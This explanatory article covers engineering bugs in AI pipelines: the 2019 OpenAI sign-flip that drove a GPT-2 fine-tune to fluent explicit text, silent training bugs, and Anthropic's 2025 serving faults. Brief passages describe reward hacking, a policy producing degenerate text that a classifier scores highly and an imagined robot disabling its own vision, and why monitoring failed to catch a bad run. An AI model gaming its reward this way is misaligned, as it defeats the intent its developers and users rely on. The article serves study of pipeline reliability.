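# Engineering bugs in AI training and serving pipelines as accidental harm

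## What counts as an engineering bug in an AI pipeline?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of a neural network act on one another. Engineers write software that produces these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them against a huge collection of text, and other software that tests the finished model and runs it for users. Together, these programs make up the pipeline. A bug is a difference between what the engineers intended a piece of that software to do and what it does. Because the software produces the weights, a mistake of a few characters can change how a model treats everyone who uses it, without anyone having decided on the change.

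How long the damage lasts depends largely on where in the pipeline the bug sits. A bug during training alters the weights, so every copy of the model has the altered weights. If the bug acts only after training, it distorts just the outputs, and stops doing so when engineers correct the code.

### From raw text to a chatbot

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and have the model guess each next token. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more likely. The loss measures how wrong the guesses are, and engineers watch it fall during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

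*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a suite of French and English models, describes a typical error at this stage. The developers' software wrote repeated copies of a document one after another into the data files, then drew files at random without shuffling the documents inside them. The loss ran about 0.3 lower than the developers expected, presumably because a model that has just read a document can easily predict the next copy. They changed the script to shuffle documents before writing them out. A correction like this protects the rest of the training but does not undo the earlier data's effect on the weights.

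Fixing an engineering bug can mean restarting training. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a plan to train SmolLM3, a small open model, on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 chips for roughly a month. After 1 trillion tokens, the model was performing worse than it should have been. The engineers had split the work of each layer across several chips, and each chip needed its own random seed, the number from which software generates random values, but the code gave them all the same one. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of the company's account, records that the fix required a full restart.

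A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions helpfully, so developers next collect human judgements. In the usual procedure, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) outlines before proposing a shorter one, people judge which of the model's answers are better, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to reproduce those judgements as a score. If the program that stores the comparisons swaps the winner and the loser in some records, those records train the reward model to give higher scores to the answers people liked less. The swap changes the reward model's weights and, through its scores, the weights of any chatbot that developers train with it. People also mislabel answers without any software fault, possibly more often when the answers are long, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a way to estimate how likely such a reversal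 is for each example. A tired annotator's mistakes can produce the same data as a faulty script, but only the fault in the script is an engineering bug.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers. The reward model gives each answer a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts away from the original language model. For mathematics or programming, they can use an automatic check of the answer instead of a reward model. An error in calculating the reward directly affects how the weights are updated. At OpenAI, a code change flipped the reward's sign, and the model learned to write what *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls "maximally bad output".

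Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some developers want to read those steps as evidence of what the model is doing, so they intend to exclude them from the reward calculation. If the code includes them anyway, that is a bug too, and it also changes the model's weights.

Testing errors are unusual among engineering bugs because they change neither the weights nor anything a user sees. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes one. To test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, the developers first converted it to another format. The conversion silently dropped a setting for how the model encodes the position of each token, so the converted copies scored worse than the originals, which accounted for part of an apparent decline late in training.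 *Practical Methodology*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, warns of the opposite case, in which a faulty test convinces developers that a poor system works well. Developers act on test results, and their decisions can outlast the bug. A bug may have influenced a decision in a similar way during the development of SmolLM3. Two newer training algorithms were often unstable at full model size, and Hugging Face chose an older one. It later suspected that a bug in how the work was split across chips had caused the instability, but has not confirmed this.

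Once the model passes its tests, the developer serves it to users. Routing software sends each request to one of many machines, where a program called the inference engine uses the model's weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. Another step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A bug can send a request to a machine with the wrong settings, distort the probabilities through a shortcut in the arithmetic, or make the picking step discard the most likely token. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) classifies 929 real bugs in inference engines and lists the signs they leave in the text, including garbled characters, incoherent or inconsistent answers, abnormal lengths and repeated strings. Such bugs don't change the weights, so good answers return once the bugs are fixed, as with the serving bugs that degraded Anthropic's Claude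 in 2025.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Such a system's software assembles the text that the model receives, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the stored history of the conversation. If the software drops the message in which a user mentioned a nut allergy, a model that works correctly may still suggest a recipe with almonds. Fixing the software stops this error too.

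The line between lasting and temporary effects is not always clear. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another (distillation), so answers spoiled by a serving bug could affect the weights of a later model. Fixing a bug also doesn't undo what people have already done because of a bad answer. Conversely, an error can damage a released file but leave the trained weights intact. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an account of Amazon's system for checking training software, reports that two training frameworks left out a whole table of weights when they exported a model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. If the original checkpoint survives, engineers can export it again without retraining.

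### Accidents, bad objectives and sabotage

The standard source for the idea of an AI accident is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems". Such behavior may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process, or commit "other machine learning-related implementation errors". Bugs belong in the last category. None of the paper's five research problems is about implementation errors, perhaps because the problems were chosen as open scientific questions and bugs seemed like ordinary engineering.

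Most bugs don't meet the definition of accidental harm, because they only waste computing time and make the model slightly worse. Accidental harm can also occur without a bug. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "accidental" to describe harm that nobody intended, and notes that a system can cause such harm while carrying out its assigned task well. The paper recommends tracing each failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these, rather than blaming the objective by default.

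Its notation helps to separate a bug from a badly chosen objective. Let $G_H$ be how well a policy does by the standard people really hold, and $G_S$ how well it does by the criterion the designers wrote down. Software adds a third quantity, $G_C$, the score the code computes. If $G_C$ departs from $G_S$, there is a bug. If $G_C$ matches $G_S$ but $G_S$ departs from $G_H$, the objective was bad. Amodei and colleagues illustrate a bad objective with an imaginary cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, and so disables its own vision. A reviewer who compared the robot's code with its design would find nothing wrong. Fixing a bug means making the code match the design, while fixing the robot requires a better design, which may be much harder to find. Bugs in a data loader or a server involve no score, but they can also be identified by comparing execution with design.

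Unwanted behaviour can also arise when the objective and the code are both right. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that learns strategies in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor. Present-day chatbots that make up facts mostly belong in this class too. Developers could, in principle, test for a bug by correcting the code, training again and seeing whether the behaviour disappears, but few people can afford to repeat a large run on suspicion. *Practical Methodology* adds a more basic difficulty, which is that developers use machine learning precisely where they cannot specify the right behaviour themselves. If a new classifier gets 5% of its test cases wrong, they cannot tell from that number whether it is a good result or the result of a mistake. This is why a bug is defined by whether the software does what its engineers intended, rather than by whether the model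 behaves as they hoped.

Sabotage differs from a bug only in the intent of whoever wrote the code. If an engineer flips a sign on purpose, the code and its effect on training are the same as if the engineer had flipped it by mistake. To tell the two apart, investigators need evidence about people, such as the record of changes and what colleagues remember. Misuse is easier to recognise because it does not require an error in the pipeline. For example, a user can get a working model to write malware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate kinds of risk.

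Some cases are borderline. In *No Second Run* (2026), AI agents searched a model's training data for the origin of three odd patterns in its replies. One pattern came from files of sensitive information and repetitive configuration text, which presumably nobody meant to include. Another came from a program that generated artificial training examples from prompts with too little variety. The program followed its instructions, but the instructions were poor. The paper counts both as pipeline defects, though by a strict definition only the stray files point to a bug. Faulty chips are another borderline case, because the software itself is correct. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) studies hardware errors that escape the usual detection and can corrupt an update to the weights. In its experiments with small models,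 recomputing the latest training step was an effective remedy.

### Crashing and silent bugs

In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish crashing bugs, which stop the program, freeze it or produce an error message, from silent bugs, which give a wrong result but let the program keep running. They found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, and 74% of them had been there for more than three years.

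Silent bugs make up at least a substantial minority of known bugs. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, of which 24.3% gave incorrect results without a crash. For inference engines, *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* puts the share without a crash above 35%. Both figures count only bugs that somebody noticed, so the true proportion is probably higher. Amazon's engineers deliberately searched for bugs in September and October 2026 and found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, of which 32 were silent. This isn't a general rate either, because they were testing newly released models that few people had yet tried to train.

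Most silent bugs seem to lie outside the code that defines the neural network. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking models before training, reviewed 18 silent training errors published by another project and judged 15 to be undetectable by any such tool. Those 15 were in places like the transfer of data between chips, the libraries that spread training over many machines, and the user's own training loop.

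A bug in training software can be harder to notice than one in ordinary software, where a wrong number usually stays wrong from step to step until somebody sees an absurd total. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss given whatever the rest of the system is doing, so if one part is broken, the others adapt to it. *Practical Methodology* gives an example involving a network's biases, which are constants added at each layer. The correct rule for updating a bias $b$ is $b \leftarrow b - \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient, which indicates how the loss changes with $b$. If a programmer leaves out the gradient and writes $b \leftarrow b - \alpha$, the bias decreases at every step regardless of the data. Yet the weights may shift to compensate, and the network's output can look acceptable.

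Andrej Karpathy's blog post *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* describes a programmer who adds mirror images of the pictures to get more training data but forgets to mirror their labels. The network can learn to recognise which pictures are mirrored and flip its predictions to match the labels. In Karpathy's experience, a misconfigured network usually "will train but silently work a bit worse".

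The same thing happens at the scale of current models. Wen and colleagues found loading code that transposed a set of matrices, swapping rows and columns, in all 32 of the specialised sub-networks in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The matrices were square, so transposing them didn't change their shape and no shape check failed. Training started at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 when the matrices were loaded correctly. The loss then fell, as it does in a healthy run, and the run passed the checks for stable training. An engineer who knew the proper starting value would have seen the problem at once, though it wasn't visible from the direction of the curve alone.

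An error can also go unnoticed because the loss doesn't measure it. The loss covers only the tokens that the software selects, so it doesn't reveal a fault in the selection. In another of Amazon's cases, the software did not select the token that marks the end of a reply. The model, GLM-5.3-Flash, went on learning from the rest of each conversation and its loss fell as usual, but it was not trained to stop. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, because the bug may corrupt the number that engineers watch. If the code computes the reward wrongly, a rising reward means that the model is getting better at the wrong task.

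## How did a flipped sign make a 2019 OpenAI model write the worst text it could?

In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and seven colleagues at OpenAI were training a language model to continue stories in a cheerful way. A bug reversed the aim of one training run, and the model ended up writing only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes the episode in one paragraph of a closing list of lessons. Reversing a sign in this kind of training usually leaves a model that writes nonsense, but this model's text stayed fluent because the same bug also flipped a second sign.

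### A model for cheerful stories

The team started with the 774-million-parameter (weight) version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, and trained it further on BookCorpus, a collection of books. They then gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens and had it continue each one for another 24 tokens. For each excerpt, labellers working through the company Scale AI saw four continuations and chose the most positive and happy one.

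The team used those choices to train the reward model, whose score for a continuation $y$ of an excerpt $x$ is $r(x,y)$. Nobody gave the scores directly. The team assumed that a labeller who sees four continuations picks number $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

and adjusted the reward model until the choices people had really made came out as probable as possible. Under this rule, a continuation that labellers keep passing over ends up with a low score, even though nobody marked it as bad.

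When the software worked, the method needed little data. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. One excerpt ends with three people at the counter of a police station, in front of a constable who is studying some papers. The original model continued with ordinary dialogue, while the trained model had the constable stand up and smile, "obviously pleased to see them".

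### What the KL penalty does

A continuation can score highly and still be bad. The team also ran a mock version of the task in which a program that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative replaced the labellers. Trained only to raise that program's score, the model produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the program rated 99.97% likely to be positive.

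To prevent this, the team subtracted the KL penalty from the score. Let $\rho$ be the original language model and $\pi$ the policy. The reward that the algorithm tries to raise is

$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

The logarithm is positive when the policy makes a continuation more likely than the original model did, so favouring odd text brings a penalty, and the number $\beta$ sets its size. The logarithm's average over the policy's own output is the KL divergence of the policy from the original model, which researchers measure in units called nats.

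If $\beta$ is fixed, there is an exact formula for the best possible policy:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of an online course on training language models, gives a short derivation. Write $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ for the right-hand side divided by its sum over all continuations, $Z$. Substituting this into the average reward and regrouping gives

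$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{opt}})$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the average reward is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{opt}}$.

The best policy's probability for each continuation is the original model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. A high score can make a fairly unusual sentence common, but a string that the original model would practically never have written stays rare unless the score is enormous or $\beta$ is tiny.

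The penalty still leaves the policy a lot of freedom. If a policy writes only one kind of text, but keeps the original model's relative probabilities within that kind, the divergence is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is that kind's share of the original model's output. For the sentiment task with human labellers, the software adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near 10 nats. At that divergence, a policy could write nothing but a kind of text that the original model produced about once in 22,000 tries.

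### Four combinations of signs

The reward has two parts, and a bug can reverse either. An invented example with four possible continuations shows the effect of each reversal. The original model writes a neutral continuation with probability 0.70, a happy one with 0.29, a sexually explicit one with 0.01, and gibberish with a probability of one in a billion. The reward model scores them 0, +1, −4 and −2 in that order, and $\beta$ is 0.5. By the formula for labellers' choices, a labeller shown all four would pick the happy one about 70% of the time and the explicit one about once in 200.

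With both signs correct, the happy continuation gets a weight of $0.29 \times e^{2}$, or about 2.14. The neutral one stays at 0.70, and the explicit one falls to $0.01 \times e^{-8}$, or about 0.000003. Dividing each weight by the total gives roughly 75% happy text and 25% neutral text.

If the scores are reversed but the penalty still works, the code maximises $-r - \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, and the optimum becomes $\rho\, e^{-r/\beta}$, again rescaled. The explicit continuation now has a weight of $0.01 \times e^{8}$, or about 29.8, compared with 0.70 for the neutral one and 0.04 for the happy one, so about 98% of the output is explicit. Gibberish also had a negative score, so the reversal makes it more likely too, but only from one in a billion to about two in a billion.

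If the sign of the KL term is wrong, the policy earns a bonus for drifting away from the original model, and the formula no longer applies. Call the score that the code uses $s$, whether or not it is reversed. The algorithm then maximises the average of

$$s(y) + \beta \log \pi(y) - \beta \log \rho(y)$$

The middle term is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the policy always writes the same continuation. The best policy therefore always writes the continuation with the highest value of $s(y) + \beta\log(1/\rho(y))$. The second part of that sum is a bonus for rarity, which is 0.2 for the neutral continuation, 0.6 for the happy one, 2.3 for the explicit one and 10.4 for gibberish. Gibberish has the highest total whether the scores are the right way round (8.4, against 1.6 for happy text) or reversed (12.4, against 6.3 for explicit text).

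| What the code maximises | Neutral | Happy | Explicit | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r - \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, as intended | 25% | 75% | about 0% | about 0% |
| $-r - \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$ | 2% | 0.1% | 98% | about 0% |
| $r + \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| $-r + \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The two gibberish results depend on how rare the gibberish is. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces the OpenAI experiments, started the sentiment task with $\beta$ at 0.15. At that value, the bonus for a one-in-a-billion string is only 3.1, and happy text would narrowly outscore it in the third row. But a real model can produce much rarer strings. GPT-2 picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, and a string of 24 tokens, each with a probability of one in 50,257, would earn a bonus of about 39. Scores from the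 reward model, which the team scaled to have a variance of 1, could hardly outweigh that.

These percentages describe the point training moves towards, and a real run may stop well short of it. In the mock task, the OpenAI team could estimate the best possible result, and they found a significant gap between it and the model's result after 2 million continuations, the length of their main runs. Longer training closed most of that gap.

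### Which signs did the bug flip?

According to the paper, a refactor (a rewrite of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged) flipped the sign of the reward. This "would usually produce incoherent text", but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Training therefore optimized the model for negative sentiment, while the penalty still kept its text close to natural language.

Read against the formula for $R$, this is puzzling. If each of the two signs had flipped once, the code would have maximised $-r + \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, and the model should have ended in gibberish. The account makes sense if "the reward" means the total, $R$, with the penalty already inside it. Negating the total reverses the score and also turns the penalty into a bonus for drift, which is why a mistake like this normally ruins the text. Negating the KL term a second time turns the bonus back into a penalty:

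$$-r + \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho} \quad\longrightarrow\quad -r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

That is the second row of the table, the only one that gives fluent text of the wrong kind. This is a reconstruction from the result the paper describes, which is enough to identify the row. The paper doesn't print the faulty code or explain how one bug reached both places. One possibility is that the program stored its sign convention in a variable $c$ and computed $c\,(r - c\,\beta\log(\pi/\rho))$, which is the correct reward when $c = 1$. Setting $c = -1$ reverses only the score, because the KL term is multiplied by $c$ twice.

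The sign is easy to get wrong because there are two reasonable ways to write the same calculation. A programmer can store the KL term as a negative number and add it to the score, or store it as a positive number and subtract it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a current library that trains models this way, describes the second. Hugging Face's 2023 walk-through of OpenAI's released code mixes the two. Its text multiplies $\beta$ by the log-ratio and adds the result to the score with no minus sign, which would reward the policy for drifting. The program itself was evidently right. ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, another version of the walk-through, prints a logged sample in which a score of −0.48 and a divergence of 11.37 give a total of −0.82. The program had therefore subtracted 0.34, which is 0.03 times the divergence.

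The OpenAI paper is also missing a minus sign. It defines the reward model's loss as the logarithm of the probability of the labeller's choice. Training lowers the loss, so anyone who copied the formula literally would teach the reward model to give the lowest scores to the text people liked best. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's code contained this error, and a specialist would add the sign without noticing it was missing.

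A wrong sign is also hard to notice in the numbers at first. In a worked example from Hugging Face, a three-token continuation has a score of 0.4, and its log-ratios after one update add up to 0.26. With $\beta$ at 0.15, the correct total reward is 0.36. Reversing the KL sign gives 0.44, which looks just as plausible in a log.

### Why the text was sexually explicit

The flipped sign turned a model meant to write happy continuations into one that wrote explicit text, not just sad text. This happened because the labellers' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content "as strongly negative" and not to choose it even when its attitude was positive. The rule was meant to keep such text out, but it also ensured that the reward model would score it far below text that was merely gloomy.

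Suppose the original model in the invented example had also written sad continuations, as often as happy ones, with a score of −1. Under the reversed reward, their weight would be $0.29 \times e^{2}$, or 2.14. The explicit text was originally 29 times rarer, but its weight is 29.8. Because the weight depends exponentially on the score, a score a few points lower outweighs a large difference in how common the text was.

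The rule about explicit text probably also gave a cleaner signal than the rest of the task, because it is much easier to judge whether a passage is sexually explicit than to judge which of four continuations is happiest. Two labellers picked the same continuation as happiest only 38% of the time, when random picking would give 25%.

The paragraph about the bug mentions people giving "very low ratings", which doesn't quite fit a procedure of choosing one continuation out of four. According to an appendix, labellers in an earlier version of the experiment gave ratings from 1 to 10, so the faulty run may date from that stage. In that case they could mark explicit text down directly; otherwise, the reward model had to learn the low score from labellers never picking such text.

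The original model must also have been able to write this kind of text. It had trained on a large collection of books, and the paper's sample excerpts include an intimate scene in which a woman lays her hand on a man's bare back. If explicit passages made up even 1% of its early continuations, each batch of 1,024 would have contained about ten of them, and the algorithm could have begun to favour them from the first update. This fits the paper's remark that the model learned the behaviour quickly. A string with a probability of one in a billion would probably never have appeared in the 2 million continuations of a full run. A policy can reach gibberish only gradually, through text that is a little stranger each time, and a working KL penalty discourages each of those steps.

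The same bug would have had different effects in the team's other experiments. One trained the model to write vivid physical descriptions, and its instructions did not mention explicit content, so a reversed reward would probably have produced vague prose. In the summarising tasks, labellers had to mark down summaries that added information not in the original. A model trained on the reverse of their judgements might have learned to make up facts in fluent English, which a developer who glanced at a few samples could easily have missed.

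The output was therefore "maximally bad", as the paper describes it, only by the standard of one reward model and within what the KL penalty allowed. Someone replying in the forum thread *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* objected that the output was nowhere near maximally bad, which is true by any broader standard.

### Why nobody stopped the run

The authors were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. Some of the usual checks might not have helped even if they had been awake. Lambert notes that practitioners watch the KL divergence during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. That check would have exposed either of the errors that produce gibberish, but in this run the KL penalty was working, so the divergence presumably looked normal.

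The scale of the scores wouldn't have revealed the bug either. The team adjusted the reward model so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's text, and multiplying every score by −1 changes neither. The average score would have fallen steeply during training if the program recorded it before the step that flipped the sign, but if the program recorded it only after that step, the average would have risen, as it does when training goes well.

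Reading the output was the surest way to notice the problem, and some people were probably doing that. In many of its experiments, the team collected labels online, with people judging fresh text from the policy while it trained. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the work, says that a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the model produced the sample. If the faulty run worked this way, labellers were reading explicit text while the researchers slept. They could decline to choose a continuation, but they had no way to report that the whole run had gone wrong.

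The paper proposes a remedy modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which an assembly-line worker can pull to signal a fault and stop the line. A similar mechanism would let any labeller halt the training. Much of what this needs already existed, since the online software paused automatically whenever too few labels had come back. The labellers could in principle have stopped the run by all refusing to answer, though it's unlikely any of them knew this.

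Labellers would have had difficulty knowing when to pull a stop cord. Their instructions had told them to expect some offensive text, so each of them would have had to judge, perhaps from a small sample, that there was now far too much of it. The cord also works only while people are looking at current output. In the same list of lessons, the paper recommends replacing online data collection with batches, which means gathering labels, training the reward model, training the policy with the reward model frozen, and then gathering labels again. The team had good reasons for this, because data collection and both kinds of training ran together in the online system, and a bug in any one of them would break everything. But while the reward model is frozen, no labeller sees what the policy is writing, so a flipped sign could do all its damage before anybody could pull the cord.

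### What popular retellings add

The story has spread well beyond readers of machine-learning papers, largely in a more dramatic form. Writer (2024), in *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, introduces an animated video in which one researcher's typo creates an "evil AI". The OpenAI paper mentions a refactor and two reversed signs, but it doesn't identify a person or call the mistake a typo. The cause could have been a single wrong character, as in the example with the invented variable $c$, or a longer piece of muddled code.

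The paper's only detail about timing is that the authors were asleep during training, but some versions also say that the researcher changed the code just before going home for the night. The task in this run was to write happy continuations of stories, with a rule against explicit text as a side condition. Other versions present the project as an attempt to give GPT-2 human values, a purpose the team only hoped its method would eventually serve. The bug affected a copy of GPT-2 that the team was training and left the original model's weights unchanged, so it's also misleading to say that GPT-2 itself became lewd.

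A more plausible embellishment is that the labellers' disapproval made the text worse. Each label against explicit text would have trained the reward model to recognise it better, and the reversed policy would then have learned to produce more of it. This could well happen in an online run, because the software retrained the reward model 19 times on new labels. Labellers who saw four explicit continuations would presumably choose the mildest, and the reversed reward would then favour the coarsest. The paper doesn't report whether the text grew more extreme in this way.

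A bug caused the incident, although retellings sometimes use it to illustrate a badly specified objective. The designers had written down a reward for happy, natural text, but the program computed something else.

### When a reversed reward leaves the text fluent

For the bug to produce fluent explicit text, the KL penalty had to keep working and be neither too strong nor too weak. If $\beta$ in the invented example rises from 0.5 to 2, the reversed reward produces only about 8% explicit text, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the original model. A strong penalty limits both what a correct reward can teach and the damage a reversed one can do. If the penalty is very weak, the policy can exploit mistakes in the reward model, as it did in the mock task, and the text may become incoherent whether or not the sign is flipped.

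Many current training recipes no longer include this penalty. Lambert reports that it is disappearing from the training of models that use tools, and that the recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, all recent Chinese systems, omit it. Lambert's group tested a small penalty on a model that works in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the group set $\beta$ to zero. A model can stay coherent without the penalty. Lambert shows one healthy run with $\beta$ at zero in which the reward climbed over about a million attempts, while the divergence from the original model rose and then fluctuated.

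The effect of a reversed sign depends on where the reward comes from. If the reward comes from an automatic check that marks answers right or wrong, reversing it would reward every wrong answer equally, whether a clever falsehood or a row of random characters, so the model would most likely just fail at the task. A reward model trained on human comparisons also ranks the bad answers against each other, and the more accurately it does this, the more precisely a reversed sign steers the policy toward the text that people most wanted to avoid.

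## How have serving bugs degraded Claude and ChatGPT?

A serving bug doesn't change a model's weights, but people may rely on the resulting faulty answers for weeks before engineers find the cause. In August and early September 2025, three such bugs overlapped in the software that runs Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In spring 2026, Claude Code, the company's programming tool, got worse for about six weeks. Anthropic traced the decline to three changes, only one of which was strictly a bug.

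### The three bugs of August and September 2025

The first bug made the routing software send some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once). In the worst hour, on August 31, this happened to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, a news report on Anthropic's September postmortem (a written account of the incident and its causes).

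An informal summary, timkellogg.me's *Anthropic full postmortem* (2025), adds that the routing was "sticky", so a session sent to the wrong servers stayed there. This concentrates the harm on fewer users. If 16% of requests were misrouted independently, a ten-message conversation would have an 83% chance of containing at least one affected answer. If whole conversations were misrouted together, roughly five users in six would notice nothing and the sixth would get affected answers throughout. Sticky routing therefore leads to conflicting user reports. It is less clear why the answers were worse on those servers. The summary's guess is that they ran a differently trained version of the model, to handle contexts of up to a million tokens.

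The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. It caused an error in the step that picks each token, so the servers sometimes chose tokens that the model had given a low probability.

The third bug was in top-k sampling, a procedure in the same step. An inference engine normally draws each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Thousands of unlikely tokens can have a combined probability of a few per cent, so drawing from all tokens occasionally produces an absurd one. Top-k sampling prevents most of these errors by keeping only the $k$ most probable tokens, rescaling their probabilities to add up to one, and drawing from those.

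Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "a" 0.04, "the" 0.03, "located" 0.01, and everything else a total of 0.02. If $k$ is 3, the engine keeps the first three and draws "Paris" with probability 0.90/0.97, or about 93%.

To find the top $k$ exactly, the engine has to compare scores for the whole vocabulary, which may be spread over many chips, every time it generates a token. An approximate search is faster but can miss a candidate. Missing "the" in the example would hardly matter, but if the search misses "Paris", the engine draws from "a", "the" and "located" with probabilities of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, even though the model gave "Paris" a probability of 90%.

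Anthropic's engineers used an approximate search on TPUs. XLA, the compiler that translates their code into instructions for the chip, had a latent bug that made it translate the search incorrectly once triggered. According to timkellogg.me, the trigger was a mismatch in precision between the chips, which computed the scores as 16-bit numbers, and another part of the program, which combined them as 32-bit numbers. When two parts of a program round the same scores differently, the highest score in one may not be the highest in the other.

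| Bug | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | August 25 to 28 |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler fault in the top-k search | Haiku 3.5 | almost two weeks from late August |

The bugs were harder to tell apart at the time. On September 9, Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), listed only two. The second entry covered Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5, and Anthropic added an older model, Opus 3, on September 12. Anthropic had probably combined the effects of the wrong TPU setting and the compiler fault in that entry.

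### Why the 2025 bugs took weeks to find

Anthropic opened its public incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the routing bug began. Part of the delay came from overlapping bugs. Each bug produced different symptoms at a different rate, and two of them affected Sonnet 4 at once in late August, so an engineer who found one cause could not assume it explained every complaint.

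Running Claude on several kinds of chip made this worse. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Two people could send the same question to the same model and only one would encounter the bug, depending on which chip produced the answer, which users don't know. Engineers who tried to reproduce a complaint on the wrong platform would see nothing wrong. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered publicly whether the choice of hardware was worth the slower development and worse customer experience.

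Anthropic's own evaluations also missed the decline. *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a post on Simon Willison's blog, quotes the company's explanation that this was partly "because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". In the example about France, a model forced to write "a" can still continue with "a country's seat of government, in this case Paris", and a test that checks only for the right city will mark the answer correct. If a fault corrupted one token in a thousand, about 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one bad token. Users would notice odd wording or a small coding mistake, while scores on many tests would barely move.

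Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may read users' conversations with Claude, particularly those not submitted as feedback. This made the bugs harder to investigate, because the most direct approach would have been to read the bad conversations. Most users would presumably still want to keep the rules. The rules also made Anthropic depend on users to volunteer reports, and the company credited detailed ones with helping it isolate the bugs.

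InfoQ reports a more basic criticism from Mike Hearn, who commented on the forum Hacker News that he was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", which are small automatic checks of single pieces of code. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, whereas a proper unit test would compare them with the right answer and fail if they differed. The objection is strong for the top-k search, because a test could compare its results with those of an exact search on thousands of random inputs. Such a test might still have missed the bug unless it ran on the same chips with the same mixture of number formats. It wouldn't have helped with the routing bug, where each server may have worked as designed. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, evaluations that run continuously on the live service, and tools for investigating users' complaints without giving up privacy.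 Hearn complained that these plans relied on still more evaluations of the whole model.

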